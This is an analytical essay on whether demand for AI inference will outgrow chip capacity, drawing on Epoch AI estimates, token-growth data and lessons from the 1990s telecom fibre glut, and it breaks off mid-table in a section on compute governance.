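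Tokens per task are the hardest factor to predict for agents. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accept at most about a million tokens per request, but an agent can make any number of requests. 张 reports that agents have tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell. Ferreira (2026) calls this growth "token amplification" in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*.

Longer requests also raise the computation per token. Epoch AI's estimates imply that lengthening the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, makes each output token take 40 times as much chip time. Longer tasks therefore increase both the number of tokens and the computation per token, so a forecast that includes only one of these increases will be too low.

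### How Epoch AI modelled capacity

Epoch AI supposed that all the Blackwell chips in the world, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, were running Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72. A rack handles many requests together as a batch. For a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds, and moving data to and from memory takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The 869 milliseconds is mostly time spent reading the model itself from memory, which the whole batch shares.

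The chips can do both jobs at once, for example by processing the next batch's input while they write the current batch's output. The time for a batch is therefore whichever is longer:

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

Larger batches are more efficient until the batch size B reaches 869, because more requests share the fixed overhead. Beyond that, arithmetic speed limits a rack to about 670,000 tokens a second. Longer inputs become limited by arithmetic at smaller batch sizes. With 25,000 input tokens, the most efficient batch is about 130 requests.

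Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips achieved only about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. This lowered the estimate for one of the older Blackwell racks to 400,000 tokens a second. Scaling up to all racks gave the three capacity figures of 20 billion, 6 billion and 500 million output tokens a second, depending on the length of the input.

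Several assumptions strongly affect the estimates. Blackwell chips provided only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so counting the rest would multiply capacity by up to 2.5. But developers also use Blackwell chips for training and research, which reduces the capacity available for inference. Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, a leading model at the time of the study, so capacity for the best models is lower too. Epoch AI also treated each request as a single exchange. Agents resend much of the same text, and chips can reuse stored results for it, so the figures for long requests are probably too low.

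Another outside estimate suggests that the capacity figures leave out something large. Epoch AI cites 5 billion tokens a second for all providers. At eight input tokens for each output token, that total contains about 560 million output tokens, or 3 per cent of capacity on short requests. At 25 to one, it contains about 190 million, also about 3 per cent of the matching capacity. Sellers would have little need to ration a service that used 3 per cent of their chips, yet Epoch AI notes that Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Larger models, training, and reserves for busy hours probably account for much of the gap, so the capacity figures are best read as an upper limit for a model of modest size, not as spare capacity that anyone could sell.

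### What the demand figures assume

The demand range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second covers only software engineers. Epoch AI started from about 30 million engineers worldwide, with a range of 20 to 50 million, and a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of developers said they used AI daily. Multiplying the two gives about 14 million heavy users.

The low estimate was based on each person using as many tokens as the average Meta employee. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about a million output tokens per person per day at 25 input tokens per output token. The high estimate was based on each person spending Apple's $300 a day on Kimi K2.6. The same money would buy a fifth as many tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which would make the high estimate about 800 million tokens a second.

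Both ends of the range count only engineers, and both come from companies with unusually large AI budgets. Apple has since lowered its limit. The high end becomes 2.7 billion a second at $200 a day and 1.4 billion a second at $100 a day.

### How fast usage is growing

Epoch AI derived its growth rate of about tenfold a year from token counts for Google and for all providers combined. Google's figures show its growth slowing. Pichai gives a monthly total of 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, an increase of about 50-fold in the first year and sevenfold in the second. Google (2025) reported growth of more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025.

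The newest figures cover tokens that pass through an API, the service that lets other companies' software call a model. Rijo reports that Google's API handled 7, 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in five successive quarters.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all tokens per month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | Over 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 7× in a year |
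| Google API, tokens per minute | 7 billion (Q3 2025) | Nearly 32 billion (Q3 2026) | 4.6× in a year |
| OpenAI API, tokens per minute | 6 billion (October 2025) | 15 billion (spring 2026) | 2.5× in about seven months |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million (Q3 2025) | Over 1 billion (Q3 2026) | 1.5× in a year |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.5× in a year |

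OpenAI's later API figure comes from the blog of Panto, a software vendor, so it deserves less trust than the others. It implies about fivefold annual growth, close to Google's.

### When demand overtakes capacity

Suppose demand D grows by a factor g_D each year and capacity S by a factor g_S. They meet after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g_D/g_S)

years. With Epoch AI's growth rates, 10 and 3.4, the denominator is 1.08. If demand starts at 4 billion tokens a second and capacity at 6 billion, they meet after 0.38 years, or four and a half months. If demand starts at 0.2 billion and capacity at 20 billion, they meet after 4.3 years. The other columns use the slower growth rates for Google's total and for its API.

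| Demand and capacity at the start (billion tokens a second) | Demand grows 10× a year | Demand grows 7× a year | Demand grows 4.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.5 | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 10 months | 15 months | 3 years |
| 4 and 6 | 4½ months | 7 months | 16 months |
| 0.2 and 6 | 3 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 0.2 and 20 | 4 years | 6 years | 15 years |

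The answer is so sensitive partly because the starting figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's capacity estimates differ by a factor of 40 and its demand estimates by a factor of 20, so the ratio of capacity to demand can vary 800-fold. Each doubling of that ratio adds nearly eight months to the wait, even at the fastest growth rate. The wait also depends on the gap between the growth rates of demand and capacity, so cutting demand growth from tenfold to 4.6-fold makes every wait about three and a half times as long.

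The estimate also compares capacity at the end of 2025 with demand at spring 2026 prices. Five months of growth would have raised capacity from 6 billion to about 10 billion, and demand of 4 billion would then take ten months instead of four and a half to catch up. With Apple's lower limit of $200 a day, it would take 15 months. Epoch AI's conclusion that a shortage was likely near is still reasonable for long agent requests, but for shorter ones it depends on choices that nobody can check closely.

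### Why tenfold growth cannot last

Epoch AI's demand estimate assumes fixed prices, so spending has to grow as fast as token use. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every day, they would spend $1.5 trillion a year, far more than anybody now pays for AI. Tenfold growth each year would take that to $150 trillion in two years, more than the world economy produces. The low end of the range costs about $75 billion a year at Kimi's price and would reach $75 trillion in three years.

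Falling prices would allow token use to grow quickly for longer. If the price per token fell by 71 per cent a year, tenfold annual growth in tokens would multiply spending by 2.9 a year, which could continue for several years because spending is starting from a low level. But such a price fall would come largely from using less chip time per token, so chip demand would also grow about 2.9-fold a year, more slowly than Epoch AI estimates capacity is growing.

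Measured usage can also understate demand, because once the chips are busy, usage can grow only as fast as capacity. Google's API usage grew 4.6-fold while its capacity grew 3.4-fold. These figures are close enough that demand could be cooling or Google could be running out of chips. Telling the two apart requires evidence about prices and usage limits as well as token counts.

### Whether token counts measure demand

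Some tokens are generated for people who did not ask for an AI answer. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that AI Overviews, the summaries Google adds to search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or some 830 trillion a month. If the company's total includes API traffic, the API accounted for a quarter of it and Google's own products for about three quarters. The number of summaries depends on Google's decisions, so it is weak evidence of what searchers would pay for.

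These unrequested tokens distort estimates of token growth more than estimates of computing load. Epoch AI estimates that Google generates about 130 million output tokens a second. Even if Google generated all of them with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, they would need less than 1 per cent of capacity on short requests. Forecasters of chip demand can leave out the summaries and use the growth of API traffic, which customers pay for.

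Prices make demand harder to forecast. Landymore (2026) argues in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that developers subsidise tokens to win customers, so today's prices could be the lowest there will ever be. But the evidence suggests that API prices are not subsidised. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 per cent on its models, and Zhang and colleagues found a median margin of 73 per cent for developers of downloadable models, though neither figure includes the cost of training. Subsidies are more likely in flat-rate subscriptions, where a heavy user pays the same as a light one.

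If prices did have to double, use would fall by 38 to 65 per cent at elasticities between 0.7 and 1.5. The larger fall would postpone the crossover by about a year if demand grows tenfold a year, but by more than three years if it grows 4.6-fold a year.

Some companies also turned token counts into a target. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Landymore reports that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. According to 张, Amazon scrapped its ranking after finding that staff used tokens just to move up it. Such use stops when the reward does, and it may have inflated the Meta figure behind the low end of Epoch AI's demand range. The distortion is probably small, because that low end roughly matches the 190 to 560 million output tokens a second that all providers appear to produce.

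### Scoring recent claims that demand would stop

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had just noticed that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was offering R1, a model close in ability to OpenAI's o1, at about one twenty-seventh of the price. DeepSeek also said it had trained the underlying model cheaply. Many investors concluded that if good AI needed so much less computing, the world would need fewer chips.

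That reaction is hard to score because a share price doesn't specify a unit, users or date, and can fall for reasons unrelated to total demand, such as fear that Nvidia would have to accept lower margins. But the underlying claim that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips has been wrong so far. Google's monthly tokens grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and Epoch AI found that inference capacity was still more than tripling each year because buyers kept installing chips.

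An opinion article in Fortune (2026) still cites DeepSeek as proof that better algorithms can reduce chip demand dramatically. They can do so for any single task but, as Jevons argued about coal, they may not reduce total demand.

Although DeepSeek's models found lasting use, the episode doesn't prove a Jevons effect either. Aubakirova and colleagues counted 14.4 trillion DeepSeek tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, more than the next three developers of open models together, and found that gains from such releases lasted beyond the first weeks. But much of that use may have come from customers who left other models. Rivals barely changed their prices in response to DeepSeek, and demand was already growing very quickly before January 2025, so later growth may have had little to do with DeepSeek.

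In autumn 2025 the investor Tunguz asked whether growth was slowing, but did not claim that it would stop. He had noticed that Google's monthly token count rose by about 250 trillion a month between May and July but by only 107 trillion a month after that. From October to May the count rose by about 270 trillion a month, so a forecast of a plateau would have been wrong within seven months.

In June 2026 Landymore wrote that customers were already tapering off their use as costs rose. Google's API volume grew by another 40 per cent between the second and third quarters, after many of the spending caps had taken effect. This is only partial evidence against Landymore's claim, because Google doesn't serve every company that cut its budget.

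### Rationing by sellers and by buyers

Growth in usage can slow because sellers have too few chips and ration access, or because buyers find the bill too high and ration their own use. Only rationing by sellers suggests that more capacity would find customers. Both kinds appeared in 2026.

Anthropic cut quotas at busy hours and encouraged customers to move work to quieter ones. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved usage allowances in September. On the same occasion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), OpenAI introduced a $500 subscription with 25 times the usage of its Plus plan and charged six times the standard price for up to eight times the speed. It also reopened its $200 plan to new customers, which suggests that capacity had been tighter before. A shortage of chips would explain most of these changes, but so would a desire to charge heavy users more.

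Apple, Uber and others capped their staff's token use because they thought the last tokens used were not worth the price. Many of those uses would probably be worthwhile if tokens were cheaper, so the caps show only that demand is limited at today's price.

### Making the forecast a range

A forecast should begin with the five parts of a checkable claim. Chip time is a better unit than tokens, because a token can take 40 times as much computing in one setting as in another. Faster chips should be counted as added capacity, and smaller models or better software as a reduction in computation per token, which is part of demand. A forecaster can easily count the same improvement twice, once as added capacity and again as lower demand.

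Each factor then needs a central guess and an uncertainty, expressed as a number to multiply and divide that guess by. The figures below are illustrative guesses for one year's growth in demand from agents.

| Factor | Central guess for growth | Multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|
| People who use agents | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tasks per person | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tokens per task | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Computation per token | 0.6 | 1.5 |
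| All four together | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The central guesses multiply to 3.6. The uncertainties should not simply multiply, since it is unlikely that every factor will come out high at once. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

f = exp(√(Σ (ln f_i)²))

where f_i is the uncertainty of each factor. This gives 2.7, and a range from 1.3-fold to nearly tenfold. Assuming the worst for every factor would have given 0.5-fold to 24-fold. The errors are probably not fully independent, because longer tasks raise both tokens and computation per token, so the true range is somewhat wider than the formula suggests.

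The next step is to check the forecast against budgets. If the price of a token falls in line with its computation, spending also grows 3.6-fold, and with twice as many users, each one spends 80 per cent more. Companies that have just cut their allowances are unlikely to accept that increase. If spending per user stays flat, demand for chip time only doubles, along with the number of users, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. A sensible forecast would therefore put most of the probability on demand growing between twofold and fourfold, leave some for much faster growth, and give the chance that demand exceeds capacity by a stated date.

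Forecasters should revise it every quarter, since a few figures would show early on whether demand was approaching its limit or only running into a shortage:

| What to watch | Saturation beginning | Shortage continuing | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid API tokens | Flat for several quarters while the price of a fixed level of ability falls | Growing about as fast as capacity while prices hold or rise | Up 40% in a quarter at Google |
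| Sellers' usage limits | Sellers raise them and use doesn't follow | Sellers cut them or charge more for speed | OpenAI cut allowances but reopened a plan |
| Companies' spending caps | Staff leave part of the allowance unspent | Staff hit the cap and ask for more | Caps falling at Apple; Uber overspent its budget |
| Chat users | Growth near zero | Sellers close sign-ups or move free users to weaker models | Gemini up about 5% in a quarter; free users moved to a weaker model |
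| Length of agent requests | Stops rising although longer requests get cheaper | Sellers limit length or charge extra for it | Still rising quickly |

The most telling sign that demand for AI inference had reached its limit would be staff leaving part of their AI allowances unspent. Lower token prices will increase use as long as staff are hitting their spending caps, but once they stop spending their full allowances, lower prices alone won't increase use much.

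## Judging whether new computing capacity will be used

Companies order chips and data centres long before anyone uses them, so they need to know when demand will arrive as well as whether it will. In the late 1990s, network companies correctly predicted that internet traffic would keep growing for decades, but many went bankrupt because they built capacity for traffic that came years later.

### The hundred-day claim

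In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Margherio, Henry and colleagues, in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, credited the estimate to UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance lines that connect cities). Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows each year by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, spent years checking this claim. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic on US backbones. Their figures up to 1994 come from the exact records of a government-funded backbone. The later figures are ranges because they come from scattered evidence. The last column shows what the claim implies for 1996 onwards.

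| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim was nearly true in 1995 and 1996, when the web first became popular and traffic grew almost tenfold a year. Traffic then roughly doubled each year, so by the end of 2000 it was less than a thousandth of what the claimed growth rate would have produced.

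Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from 1994 to 2000, every internet user in the world would have been using 1.5 megabits a second around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 0.028 megabits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in late 2000 the head of the network company Level 3 was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, which he took as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up.

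The claim lasted so long partly because nobody checked how old it was. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an industry report that traced it to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, UUNET's owner, and to data that ended in 1996. People also confused capacity with usage. In *Re*, a 2010 reply on a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko found that UUNET's statements from 1998 to 2000 were nearly all about the size of its network. At the end of 2000, UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use falls by three quarters every year, so the capacity growth that investors took as evidence of demand was a sign of overbuilding.

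Some network builders expected new capacity to create its own traffic. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States, and it said in a press release that afternoon use had already passed 80 of the new 90 megabits a second. But according to the network's logs, daily traffic rose by less than a third, and average use of the link fell from nearly 60 per cent to about 35 per cent. The Swiss academic network tripled a badly congested link at the end of 1998, but traffic kept growing at about its previous rate of 88 per cent a year. Both cases cover universities, and JANET's covers only a few weeks, so they leave out the services that people later invented because bandwidth was cheap.

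### How much fibre lay idle

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, according to slides by Odlyzko on the crash. Engineers also learned to send dozens of channels down one fibre, each on its own wavelength of light, so potential capacity grew much faster than mileage.

In 2001 InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reported that companies had laid more than $90 billion of fibre in four years and that only 2.6 per cent of it was in use. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share in use at 5 per cent. Such figures often mixed up different measures. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) explained that a widely quoted 3 per cent from the investment bank Merrill Lynch was average traffic as a share of active capacity. It estimated that carriers had lit 35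 per cent of their fibre, meaning they had connected the equipment that sends light through it.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fibre lit | 35% (Merrill Lynch, 2001) or 10% (TeleGeography, early 2003) |
| Channels lit, on fibre that carried traffic | 10% (TeleGeography) |
| Average traffic as a share of active capacity | 6.6% in 2000, 10.7% in 2002 (Merrill Lynch, revised) |

TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks the world's cables, thought that carriers were using about 1 per cent of the channels their fibre could hold. The spare capacity had cost relatively little, because fibre was cheap and most of the cost of a route lay in buying rights of way and digging trenches. A sensible company therefore put in far more strands than it needed and added the expensive electronics one channel at a time.

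The share of active capacity in use is a better measure of the excess. Networks need spare capacity for busy hours, and historically their average use was only 15 per cent. At 6.6 per cent, the networks of 2000 had about 2.3 times the active capacity they would normally need. If carriers had stopped adding capacity then, traffic growing 12.6-fold a year would have filled the excess in four months, so a company that believed in that growth rate had little reason to fear building too much. Filling the excess would have taken 14 months if traffic doubled each year, and two years if it grew by 50 per cent a year.

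The fibre industry responded to the glut by predicting a shortage. OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, multiplied average use in 2002, 10.7 per cent of capacity, by ten to allow for busy hours. The result was 107 per cent, and it expected carriers to run short that winter. Merrill Lynch thought busy hours were only five or six times the average, which gives 54 to 64 per cent. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association expected a shortage by 2003 at the latest that would leave some people without a dial tone. eWeek's *Study* reports that the consultancy TeleChoice called the glut largely a myth after examining 22 major routes, of which 14 were running at 70 per cent of capacity. Merrill Lynch expected average use to return to 15 per cent around the start of 2004. That was closer to what happened, at least on the Atlantic, where cable operators began adding capacity again in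 2004.

### Bankruptcies while traffic grew

In October 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, listed more than 60 bankruptcies in telecommunications, nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion fall in market value. *Remarks of Michael K. Powell* (2002) blames investors who should have seen that the revenue was not coming, and government policy that had encouraged too many competitors. Demand did not collapse, though, as US internet traffic grew by 85 per cent that year and Odlyzko's slides show that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising.

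A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. Global Crossing laid the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established telephone companies. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 discussion among network operators, Odlyzko says the company's business plan correctly assumed that demand would double each year, but also assumed, wrongly, that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable ships and permits. The hundred-day claim had persuaded many others to build, and they obtained all three. Research into demand would not have revealed this mistake about supply. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land, which added to its troubles.

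According to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*, companies laid ten cables worth $10 billion across the North Atlantic between 1998 and 2003. Prices collapsed. Lightwave's *Trans-Atlantic bandwidth faces a capacity shortage* (2009) reports that a 10-gigabit-per-second channel cost about $14,000 a month that year. That price covered the equipment at the ends but not the cable, whose cost the owners had written off in bankruptcy. Owners after the crash could therefore make money at prices that had ruined the companies that laid the cables.

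Customers did use the capacity. Om.co's *Bandwidth Glut Almost Over?* described long-distance carriers lighting dark fibre again in 2006 as households took up broadband. Cablefax's *TeleGeography Long Haul Bandwidth Demand Grows* put growth in international capacity needs at more than 22-fold over seven years, or about 56 per cent a year. In 2009 TeleGeography forecast that the Atlantic cables would be full by 2014, and the first new one in over 12 years opened in September 2015, according to Marine Technology News' *Hibernia Express Ready for Service* (2015).

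The builders did not foresee who would eventually use the capacity. By 2022 content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, accounted for 92 per cent of the capacity in use across the Atlantic, according to TeleGeography's *Global Bandwidth Research Executive Summary* (2023). When the boom began, Google was a new company, Amazon sold books and Meta did not exist.

Odlyzko has the impression, though he would like better data, that carriers never used much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre soon came on the market. Many carriers had buried four pipes and put fibre in only one, so they pulled the newer fibre through the other three. The trenches therefore kept their value even though the original fibre lost most of its value.

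### Whether token counts are better evidence

Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens was growing tenfold a year has much better evidence behind it than UUNET's similar-sounding hundred-day claim, which had no published measurements to support it. Google has published counts of its own tokens for several years. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt weekly figures for every model on the OpenRouter marketplace from 437 archived web pages and checked them against the marketplace's own data service. Use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, about 35-fold a year.

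The outside estimate for all providers together is weaker, because nobody can check it against the companies' books.

Good measurements can still go out of date. Google's token growth has already slowed to well below tenfold a year, so an investor who assumes tenfold growth for 2027 would repeat the mistake of people who used 1996 data in 2000.

Volume is also a poor guide to income. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones generated at most 1,500 terabytes of traffic a month, while the internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000. But Coffman and Odlyzko found that mobile companies earned about $49 billion that year and internet providers less than $25 billion, so mobile traffic brought in at least 25 times as much per byte. Revenue per token also varies, since sellers charge far less for text they have already processed.

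Revenue is therefore the better guide for builders, and the figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how fast it is growing. Over a leading model's first year, total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold and the typical leading model's own revenue fell by 8 per cent. The fall would have been 67 per cent if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue. That implies that the developers' revenue grew by a factor of

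12.2 × (1 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 4.4

in a year. This is less than half of tenfold, but far faster than internet traffic grew after 1996.

### Forecasts of electricity for computing

The internet boom also produced a famous forecast about electricity. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet used about a pound of coal for every two megabytes of data. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with objections from Lovins, an energy analyst. According to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, Huber and Mills estimated that devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8 per cent of American demand. Including other computers and chip manufacturing, they put the share at 13 per cent and predicted that it would reach half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

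Huber and Mills's forecast of a rise from 13 to 50 per cent in ten years required growth of only 14 per cent a year. Their starting point was the larger mistake. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo that replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, cut his estimate for the internet by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 per cent of electricity demand. At 14 per cent a year, that would have grown to about 4 per cent by 2009.

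Actual use was lower still. In *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, Koomey estimated that data centres used between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent of American electricity that year. Computers in homes and offices would add to this, but not nearly enough to reach half. A 2007 forecast by the US Environmental Protection Agency was also too high, mainly because companies installed fewer servers than it had assumed. In a 2026 presentation, NASEO, the national association of state energy officials, set the 1999 article beside the 2010 figure as an example of poor forecasting.

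Computing in data centres then grew much faster than its electricity use. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study that Koomey, Eric Masanet and colleagues published in *Science*. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of virtual machines running in the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold, while the data centres' electricity use rose only 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per virtual machine therefore fell by 84 per cent, or about 20 per cent a year. New use offset this saving almost exactly, which puts data centres close to a Jevons effect.

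AI has almost certainly ended the balance between growth in computing and gains in energy efficiency. The computing capacity of AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so operators would have to cut the energy per calculation by 71 per cent a year to keep electricity use level. Epoch AI counted about 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. At roughly 120 kilowatts each, these racks would use about 50 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly, a quarter of what all data centres used in 2018. Cooling and all the other AI chips would add to that.

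Extrapolating from 1999 gave far too high a forecast of electricity use, and extrapolating the flat trend from 2018 would have given too low a forecast for 2026. Power companies can survive overestimating demand more easily than chip owners can, because a power station built for data centres that never open can sell its electricity to other customers for decades.

### What two idle years cost

An asset that would earn the same amount every year loses d/L of its value if it sits idle for d years of an L-year life. With two idle years, a chip with a five-year life loses 40 per cent of its value, and a cable with a 25-year life loses 8 per cent.

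Assets rarely earn the same amount every year, because rents fall as better equipment arrives and because money received later is worth less. If k is the two rates added together, the share lost is

(1 − e^(−kd)) / (1 − e^(−kL))

which gets closer to d/L as k approaches zero.

| Asset, idle for its first two years | Constant earnings | k = 10% a year | k = 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with a three-year life | 67% | 70% | 76% |
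| Chip with a five-year life | 40% | 46% | 58% |
| Cable with a 25-year life | 8% | 20% | 45% |

The last column explains how owners of long-lived cables could lose so much so quickly. When the price of bandwidth falls fast, a cable earns most of its money early, so a 25-year lifespan gives its owner little protection. Odlyzko similarly thought the 25-year contracts on which companies sold undersea capacity were useful for about three years, because with traffic doubling each year, a customer would then need almost ten times as much capacity and have little reason to keep the original link. In 2002 operators shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, because a single channel on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much.

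The economic life of AI chips is disputed. Zhang and colleagues note that the chips' owners spread the cost over five or six years, and that some investors consider this too long. Two idle years would use up a third of a six-year life and two thirds of a three-year one.

The fibre boom also shows which parts of a data centre are safer to build early. The building and its grid connection are like the trench and the empty pipes, since they last for decades and can serve equipment that nobody has designed yet. Chips are like the fibre and its electronics. A company that expects demand but doesn't know when it will come can secure land and power first and buy the chips as late as possible. This only works if chips are available at short notice, which they are not during a shortage.

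### The AI buildout

The four largest US cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is more than five times what companies spent on fibre in the four years to 2001, without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40 per cent of real US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

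Suppose companies spend $500 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, and their cost of capital is 10 per cent a year. To cover their cost, each year's purchases have to earn about $132 billion annually, so once five years of purchases are in use together, they have to earn about $660 billion a year. Earnings also have to cover power, staff and research. The real requirement is lower to the extent that the money goes on buildings, which last longer, and on ordinary cloud services. For comparison, meeting the demand that Epoch AI estimated for software engineers alone would cost between $75 billion and $1.5 trillion a year at the prices it used.

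Much of that income has to come from a few AI developers, whose products lose value quickly. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 per cent in its first year, mostly because rivals release better models. A developer that signs a five-year contract for chips is therefore relying on a long series of future models. If the developer fails, the chips' owner can rent them to a competitor, since they can run any company's models. This doesn't protect the owner if demand falls across all developers.

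### The case for a glut

The mechanism that ruined Global Crossing is present again. Builders all see the same rationing and token growth, so they order at once, and each can be right about total demand but wrong about its own share. Demand may also grow more slowly than supply. If demand for chip time doubles each year while capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, a market that starts in balance will have 2.9 times the capacity it needs after two years. Even if building then stopped, demand would take another 18 months to catch up, which is nearly a third of a chip's life.

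Better software can add capacity without new chips, as extra wavelengths did for fibre. One example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that it raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use it already, but another gain of that size would be like nearly doubling the number of chips in the world. It would arrive within months, while existing orders for new hardware remained in place. Cheaper tokens would bring in some new use, but with elasticity estimates near one, it might not be enough to fill the chips.

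### The case for a shortage

In 2001, carriers had more backbone capacity than they could sell, whereas in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their customers' usage limits. Makers of memory and hard drives have raised prices sharply and still cannot fill their orders, which is hard to explain if data centres are buying equipment they do not use.

Revenue growth also supports this reading. If the largest developers' revenue grew 4.4-fold in a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, revenue per unit of capacity rose about 30 per cent. During the fibre boom, revenue grew far more slowly than capacity. The comparison is rough because the two AI figures cover slightly different periods and developers also use chips for training.

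An AI developer with spare chips can use them to train larger models or run more experiments. This keeps the chips busy without bringing in money straight away, so it delays a glut's effect on prices and makes the glut harder to see. Owners of dark fibre had no such alternative use for it.

On this evidence, the computing market in late 2026 is closer to a shortage than a glut. The risk of a glut is greater for the chips companies are ordering now, because the growth rates that justified those orders will have changed by the time the chips arrive.

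### Observations that would separate them

Sellers' statements are weak evidence, since Level 3 and the fibre manufacturers reported or predicted shortages throughout the glut. Measurements are harder to bend:

| What to measure | In a glut | In a shortage | In the fibre boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips two or three years old | Falls towards the cost of running them | Holds even after faster chips arrive | Prices fell until they no longer covered the cable |
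| Use after a seller adds capacity | Rises slightly | Fills the new capacity within weeks | JANET's traffic rose by less than a third after its link doubled |
| Revenue compared with capacity | Grows more slowly | Grows at least as fast | Grew far more slowly |
| Where buyers get the money | Mostly loans and new investment | Mostly their own customers | Telecommunications companies owed about $650 billion in 2001 |

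Rent for older chips is the most informative of these. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the rack and the building, and runs 80 per cent of the time for five years. It has to earn about $1.14 for each hour it runs to recover that cost without interest. It draws 1.7 kilowatts, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Because the $40,000 is already spent, an owner with no better offer will accept any rent above 14 cents plus upkeep. Rents can therefore fall by more than four fifths while every chip stays in use, and a data centre that rents out all its chips at 30 cents an hour each would still be part of a glut.

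## What growing demand means for governing AI through chips

Chip scarcity earns money for investors and makes compute governance easier. Rules that work while every chip has a buyer may fail when owners are renting out otherwise idle chips for 30 cents an hour.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case for compute governance. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and only the last depends on physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm once somebody publishes it. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips can't be copied, and the same computing power can't serve two users at once. The paper identifies four properties that make chips easier to govern, and growing demand affects each of them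 differently:

| Property | Evidence in 2024 | Effect of growing demand |
|---|---|---|
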